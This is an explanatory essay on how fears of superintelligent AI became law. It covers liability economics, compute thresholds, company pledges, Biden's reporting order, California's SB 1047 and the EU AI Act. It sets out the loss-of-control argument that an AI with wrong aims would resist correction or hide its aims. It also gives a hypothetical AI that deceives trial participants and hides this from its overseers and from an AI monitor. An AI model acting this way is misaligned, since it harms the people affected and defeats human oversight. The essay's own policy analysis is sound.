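# From warnings about superintelligent AI to binding law: what the first legal safety rules require and change

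## What it takes to put fears about superintelligence into law

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. It remains hypothetical, though several of the largest AI companies have named it as a goal. Since 2024, the European Union and a few American states have passed laws requiring these companies to assess and report severe dangers from their models, and some lawmakers have since proposed banning superintelligence. One worry behind this legislation is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the direction of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily correct. Mathematicians and philosophers first raised this worry, and it has proved awkward to turn into law.

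### The control argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined that condition at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, which is close to Good's definition. It excludes even the strongest chess program and any system that merely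 matches a competent professional.

In its current form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI that outperforms people at research can speed up the making of better AI, perhaps faster than people can check the results.
2. Developers train models on data and do not write out their aims line by line, and nobody can yet verify what aims a trained model has acquired.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or alters it. A system with a wrong aim therefore has a reason to resist correction, or to hide that it needs any.
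4. A system more capable than its overseers could succeed at this, and they might not get a second attempt.

People who reject the conclusion usually dispute one of two premises. Some doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen, because research needs chips, experiments and money as well as intelligence. Others doubt that trained models have aims stable enough to defend. A legislator could share either doubt and still act on the argument, because a small probability of a very large loss can justify a burdensome precaution. However, nobody has measured the probability in this case.

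Most safety law grew out of accidents, such as boiler explosions and car crashes, which let officials count the dead and see which precautions helped. There is no such record for superintelligence. Inspectors also can't measure how dangerous a model is the way they measure the pressure in a boiler, because a model is a very long list of numbers whose abilities appear only when someone tries it out, and may not appear even then. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not seen in existing ones. A law must therefore pick out the models that deserve attention without knowing what they can do. Legislatures are also used to correcting their mistakes after the harm is done, when victims can be compensated and the statute amended. That would be impossible after human extinction, when, as the law professor Gabriel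 Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, nobody could bring a lawsuit.

### Which documents bind anyone

Public debate often lumps together documents with very different legal force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company that makes it, and only morally in most cases | Customers, staff and the press; a consumer agency if the company deceives the public | The company rewrites it |
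| Resolution | Nobody; it records a legislature's opinion | Nobody | A later resolution, or neglect |
| Executive order | Government agencies; companies only where an existing statute gives the president power over them | The agencies | The next president revokes it, or a court blocks it |
| Code of practice | The companies that sign it | A regulator, which can treat the code as a way to meet a duty in a statute | A signatory withdraws, or the authorities revise it |
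| Ordinance | People and businesses within a city's reach | City officials and local courts | The council repeals it, a court strikes it down, or state or federal law overrides it |
| Statute | Everyone whom it names within the jurisdiction | A regulator or attorney general, and the courts | The legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or, for a state statute, federal law overrides it |

Preemption, the overriding of state or local law by federal law, matters a good deal here because American AI safety law has so far come from the states. Voluntary codes can also be tied to binding law. A company that declines to sign a European code of practice must still meet any duty the underlying statute imposes and find another way to show that it complies.

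Any rule with real force over a developer has five parts: whom it binds, what triggers it, the duty, the proof of compliance and the sanction. The EU's AI Act has all five. It binds providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes the trigger for the Act's heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider's notices and records serve as proof of compliance, and the Commission can fine it if it does not comply.

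A rule is about as strong as its weakest part. If a statute orders a developer to publish a safety plan but gives no outsider the right to check it, the public can only rely on the developer's word. The weak point of a ban on superintelligence is its trigger, because somebody has to decide when a model counts as superintelligent.

### Rules before harm, lawsuits after it

A legislature can address a danger before harm occurs, through regulation, or afterwards, through liability. Regulation requires the operator to meet a standard whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under liability, the operator decides how careful to be, and the prospect of paying victims for any harm gives it a reason to take care. In American tort law, which governs such claims, victims must usually prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was.

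The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), identified four conditions that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better. Liability has the advantage where private parties understand the risk better than the authorities do. It loses that advantage where the injurer could not pay in full for the harm or might never be sued. The fourth condition, administrative cost, may favor liability because, as Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), liability's costs arise only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator generally spends money more often.

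For frontier AI these conditions conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. Their ability to pay is the problem, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a formula for it. Let *x* be the money a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society wants the smallest possible total of

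*x + p(x) × h*.

The firm, however, looks for the smallest total of

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is everything the firm owns. The expression *min(h, y)* stands for whichever of the two is smaller, since a court cannot collect more than the firm has.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion wants to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the firm can lose only its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion even if the victims are certain to sue. If another year of testing would cost the firm $30 billion and remove the danger, society would be $70 billion better off with the testing. The firm's owners would be $20 billion worse off, so they have a financial reason to skip it.

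Courts can raise damages to make up for injurers who often escape suit. In Shavell's account, if only one injurer in four ever has to pay, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive to take care. This does not help with the trillion-dollar firm, which already cannot pay the damages before they are multiplied. If the disaster also destroys the courts, the probability of having to pay, *q*, falls to zero, and so do the expected damages.

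In Shavell's model, regulation is also flawed, because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is. It sets one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Often the best policy is to use both regulation and liability, with the standard as a minimum and liability leading riskier firms to exceed it. But if firms' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

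### Could punitive damages close the gap?

Weil thinks liability can be fixed. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from strict liability, which American courts already apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*). Weil would add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would let courts collect damages after a near miss, since they may be unable to collect after a catastrophe.

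His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and the AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

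The award is 200 times the compensation, and Weil concedes that American courts resist high multiples. They also require proof of malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for damages based on a harm that never happened. He thinks legislation could remove these obstacles. Some object that juries cannot estimate the risk of catastrophe. Weil answers that regulators must estimate it too, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier, before they can learn from a system's failure. This is a good answer, but the size of the award would still depend on an estimate that experts may dispute by a factor of a hundred.

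Near misses may not happen, which is a harder problem. The trillion-dollar firm in the earlier example faces only $10 billion of an expected $100 billion loss, so it needs another $90 billion of expected punishment to behave as society would wish. If a near miss were certain, an award of $90 billion would be enough, and the firm could pay it. If only one such release in ten produced a near miss, the award would have to be $900 billion, almost everything the firm owns. Below a 9% chance, no award the firm could pay would be large enough. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly where developers expect few warning shots. Replying to readers of his summary, he also grants that firms might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large one, and he wants the formula for damages to guard against that.

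Weil's other proposal is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before release, a developer would have to persuade an insurer, or investors willing to put up the capital, to cover the risk. This brings in a more cautious decision-maker and makes an over-optimistic company pay for risk from the first day. It does not remove the ceiling, because an insurer that covers another $500 billion will charge only for the risk of losing that amount. That brings the expected private cost in the example to $15 billion, still far short of $100 billion. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that some harms would be too large for any plausible policy. The insurance requirement would, however, stop a release that nobody will underwrite, and in that case it works much like a licence. Weil calls it a bit of a hybrid of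 liability and regulation.

So liability can help with ordinary injuries and with disasters that smaller accidents are likely to precede. The incentive it creates is weakest for a sudden loss of control, which is the outcome the control argument describes and the one with the highest stakes. The case for rules that apply beforehand seems to me to rest mostly on that weakness.

### Counting operations

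Rules that apply before anyone knows what a model can do need a trigger that someone can check that early. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains models above a set size, usually measured in compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why compute is useful for this purpose. More compute has generally meant more capability, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can help verify it. Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a threshold keeps small companies out of scope.

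A common estimate is

*operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens*.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The European Commission's guidelines include the example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives 7.5 × 10²² operations for this model. Multiplying six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the same result.

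Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10¹¹ times 1.56 × 10¹³ is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10²⁶ in the American federal order of 2023. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would exceed the American threshold, at 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about that much training compute, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Released in February 2025, it was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold covers more models every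 year.

Training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute. Then developers began to train models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written jointly with writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. o1 likely took less than 10% more compute to train, but it scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from using more compute to answer each question.

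Other methods improve a model in ways that a simple count of its training compute misses. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and the usual count includes the student's training but not the teacher's. Developers also use other models to generate training text; the AI Act counts that compute, though the 2023 federal order did not. After release, tools such as web search and a coding environment make a model more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. In its example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. A developer could have the more capable system and still be a hundredfold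 below the threshold.

None of these critics offers a replacement that is as easy to use. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are harder to run and mostly have to wait until the model exists. Erben and colleagues would keep the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and would have regulators review its level regularly. Heim and Koessler would also use it as a first filter, then use evaluations of the model itself to decide which safeguards the developer must adopt.

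## 2023 and 2024: company promises, a federal reporting order and a vetoed California bill

### Two open letters and a blueprint

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Elon Musk signed the letter. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

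Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement committed them to nothing, which probably made it easier to sign, but legislators who raised the subject could now cite the companies' own leaders.

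Neither text explained what a law should contain. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave a first outline that July. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and models spread when someone copies or steals them. They proposed a body to set safety standards, a duty on developers to register with the government and report to it, and some means of enforcement, possibly a licence. At a minimum, they wanted developers to assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model after release. The California bill of 2024 included most of these proposals,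 but not the licence.

### What the companies promised

Governments began with voluntary promises from companies. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

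The companies promised to "red-team" their models (deliberately attack them to find faults) and to share what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameter values that would let a thief run the model, and to reward outsiders who found weaknesses. The other four pledges concerned labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The pledges were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

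The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have released an untested rival to GPT-4 without breaking its promise. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, went further. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models and when it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. But each company set its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had exceeded it.

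The best evidence on whether the companies kept their promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examines the White House pledges. It splits the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and applies each question to all 16 companies. A company scored a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

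The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with four. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven got zero. The paper gives two averages for this category, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower one can be right. The category had three questions, so if none of the other five companies got full marks, the average cannot be higher than 21%.

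A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Except in the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any, and a firm may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Other scores are generous. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum that shares safety information because they had joined a consortium run by a government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government test their models. The pledge on labelling had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed it automatically.

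The study also doesn't show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House asked for. More than a year after most of the companies signed, a reader of their own publications could confirm only about half of what they had promised, and nobody was responsible for checking the rest.

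### A reporting duty borrowed from defence law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first binding federal duty for developers of the largest models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The act allows the president to demand information from companies to study what an industry can do.

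The order covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such a risk: help for amateurs who want to make weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example brought loss of control, until then mostly a subject for researchers and open letters, into a binding federal document.

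Until the Department of Commerce could write something better, the order used numbers to pick out the models and machines:

| What the company has | Level at which it must report |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links between the machines |

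A cluster running at the full 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so the training would take longer. Because companies had to report the clusters as well as the models, the government would learn which machines could train a reportable model before anyone had used them to do so.

A developer had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the weights, how it protected the training and the weights, and the results of its red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, the developer had to hand over any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

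Commerce sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would report any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, roughly the working time of two or three employees.

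On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of revoked orders, including ones on refugees and drug prices. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary pledges remained in place because no one revoked them.

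The obvious weakness of a duty created by executive order is that it may not last. Biden's order also relied on the Defense Production Act, which limited what he could ask for. The act let him demand information, and the order's reporting section required nothing more. A company whose tests showed that its model could help build a biological weapon had to report the result but could then release the model anyway. Commerce had to present even its questions about safety as a matter of military supply, and its proposal explains at some length that makers of tanks, missile launchers and spy equipment will need reliable AI. The law also required the department to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders learned nothing from them about whether the companies were keeping their pledges.

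But Trump's revocation left in place both the statute and the 2012 order through which Commerce had received its power to run such surveys. Later presidents could therefore restart or stop the surveys within weeks.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California tried to make a more durable rule. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed the final version in late August. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains all five parts of a working rule, in much more detail than the federal order.

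The California bill would have bound anyone who trained a "covered model". Until 2027, that would have meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. A company that adapted somebody else's covered model would have counted as a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

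The bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". The definition covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last clause described loss of control in statutory language, and a prosecutor would not have needed to prove that the model had any intent. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

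Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded, which a developer cannot switch off. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down.

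Before putting the model to use, the developer had to run those tests and record them in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The strictest provision barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Covering use as well as release matters because a company can use a model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, and AI that does AI research is particularly important in the control argument.

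A developer would have shown its compliance in several ways:

- It would publish its protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details blacked out, and give the state attorney general the full version on request.
- From 2026 an outside auditor would examine its compliance every year and write a report, which the developer would publish on the same terms.
- A senior executive would sign a yearly statement of compliance.
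- The developer would report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. These included the theft or escape of model weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

Employees could also take their concerns to the attorney general, and the company could not punish them for it.

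The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. These sums are small compared with the harms the bill defines and with the largest developers' revenue. The attorney general could also have sought compensation and punitive damages, which are subject to the limits on liability that Shavell described. The injunction was probably the most useful remedy, because a judge could have stopped a release before it did any harm.

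For that to work, someone had to know that the release was dangerous. The bill was weaker on this point than its critics often suggested. It required neither a licence nor official approval for a model. The developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and could have sent its statement to the attorney general up to 30 days after the model came into use. An auditor would have checked the developer once a year. Between audits, the state would have relied on incident reports and on employees willing to speak up.

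### The fight over the bill

Wiener presented the bill as a modest step, a "commonsense measure" that would write into law the big companies' existing promises to test their models for severe risks, as ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports. He also told a reporter that lawmakers had a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and then lamenting it, and that this time they should act first. Bengio supported him, as did the Center for AI Safety and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

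Some support came from inside the industry. The analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who listed among the dangers a loss of control over autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". Musk backed the bill in August. Anthropic, after obtaining several of the changes it had requested, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill had seemed uncontroversial at first, when the state Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1.

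Gluck (2024) notes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules on national security and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers away. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, agreed that regulation to promote AI safety was critical but claimed that this bill would have put California's position as the world's centre of innovation "at tremendous risk".

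The dispute about open models had more substance. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would hurt developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and change, as well as the university researchers who depend on them. The final definition of shutdown addressed part of this objection because it did not cover downloaded copies. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that copies of its model did not cause critical harm, even if someone else had removed the safeguards. It is hard to see how anyone could honestly give that assurance about a model that was both highly dangerous and freely downloadable. Supporters could defensibly reply that such a model should stay private, but they would be conceding that the bill might have made it legally impossible to release the most capable models openly.

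The claim about lost innovation is harder to believe, at least in the short run. When the legislature voted, the Commerce Department could find few if any models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the first one in Epoch AI's data appeared only in February 2025. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models would have had no duties under the bill unless they spent more than $10 million on computing to adapt a covered model. The bill might have hurt them indirectly by making large developers slower or more reluctant to release models, but nobody could measure that effect in advance.

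### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agrees with Wiener that California can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepts that the state may have to act alone if Congress does nothing. He objected to the bill's design, so his objections can be checked against its text.

The governor first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He was right about which models the bill covered. A model trained on DNA sequences might help someone design a pathogen even at a tiny fraction of the bill's threshold. The federal order had addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, and California could have done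 the same. A gap in coverage is normally a reason to widen a law, but the veto left developers of both small and large models free of the bill's duties.

The bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and Newsom objected to this as well. These factors matter for an AI system that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, because the harm depends on how people use it. The setting matters much less for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A model that could plan an attack on the power grid is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot, and a model that escapes control may do so inside the developer's own laboratory.

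Newsom's claim that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performs them, is the one that least fits the bill's text. No provision regulates a function, so the developer of a covered model that summarised emails would have faced no rule about summarising emails. The developer would have had to test the model for critical harm, which makes sense if the same model can also write malicious code. Newsom is right only in that the developer would have had to pay for the protocol and the audit even if every customer had used the model for trivial things.

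Newsom argued that a framework for AI has to keep pace with the technology, and his criticism of the bill on this point was partly right. The bill would have required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds and issue new safety guidance by January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the changes. (Newsom described this board as overseeing the development of the models, but its only power over developers would have been to approve regulations and guidance.) His best example would have been the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which he did not mention. The agency could not have changed this threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. Because computing gets cheaper and developers learn to do more with less of it, a model covered in 2027 could have had an equally capable successor in 2030 that cost $60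 million and fell outside the law.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading. Few people would disagree, but this is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe. Much of the relevant evidence consists of test results and near misses, and developers hold most of it. SB 1047 would have made them record the tests, report the incidents and pay for the audits, so by rejecting the bill for lack of evidence, Newsom also gave up a way to collect that evidence.

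So Newsom's veto message identifies one real gap in the bill, small specialised models, and partly identifies another. An amendment could have fixed both, and neither explains why California was better off with no rule for the largest models in the meantime. Newsom may have given more weight to the industry's warnings than his stated reasons suggest. He begins the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warns several times against stifling innovation. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, expressed its disappointment in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), calling the bill the country's most promising chance for responsible guardrails.

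### The working group's turn to transparency

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

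Newsom's experts warned that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm. They took no position on any particular bill, but their recommendations focused mainly on disclosure. They said developers should publish how they obtain their data, manage safety and security, and test models before release. They also said the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who probe a model for faults, and the government should collect reports of serious incidents, much as it does for aircraft. They thought compute was a useful measure for deciding when rules should apply but a poor one to rely on alone, and that any threshold should be easy to revise.

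This reasoning addresses the problem Newsom left open. If officials lack the evidence to write good safety standards, and developers have it, a law should first require developers to disclose it. Wang and her colleagues had reached a similar view after finding that they could confirm little about the companies' public promises. Disclosure also places little burden on a careful developer, which makes a law requiring it easier to pass.

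A law that only requires disclosure does less once there is evidence of a serious danger, because the developer has to tell people about the danger but still decides whether to release the model. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required its developer to be able to switch it off. The working group recommended neither requirement. In July 2025, Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations.

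## The European Union's duties for the largest models, 2024 to 2026

Newsom's veto left California without a rule for the largest models, but their developers already had to prepare for one in Europe. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in May 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. These duties resemble parts of SB 1047. California's attorney general would have had to sue to enforce that bill, whereas the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to withdraw it.

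### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, drafted the Act in 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. Software that ranked job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. A model that could do both tasks did not clearly fit this scheme.

National governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, according to the timeline in European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of the underlying models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough, at first without penalties. The compromise of 9 December 2023 required every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright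 policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models would also have to address systemic risk, and a code of practice would supply the detail.

### Systemic risk in the text

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, as it might when thousands of companies build products on one faulty model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In principle, then, an unchanged model can drop out of the category once competitors overtake it.

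The explanatory text before the articles mentions control, though the definition does not. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. It also includes the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, which is close to the first step of the control argument. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. Developers therefore had good reason to treat loss of control as a systemic risk, but no article specified what they had to do about it.

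The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This second route partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds miss small models and models that reason at length, but someone has to notice such a model first. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that companies can contest the presumption by showing that, given its capabilities, a model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, but it has so far kept the 2024 figure.

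A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Requiring notice once the developer learns that it will meet the condition matters because training can pass the threshold quickly. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which Biden's order required a report, would reach it in about 28 hours. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* justifies early notice on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing beforehand.

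Article 55 adds detail to the other duties of the provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also reduce risks, including any that stem from the model's development. It must report incidents without undue delay and suggest possible remedies in its reports, and it must secure the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

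*Recital 114*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should evaluate a model especially before it first reaches the market. But providers do not need permission to train or release a model, and Article 55 sets no limit on acceptable risk.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

These duties take up less than a page, so the Act called for a code to explain them. Independent experts wrote it, with Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

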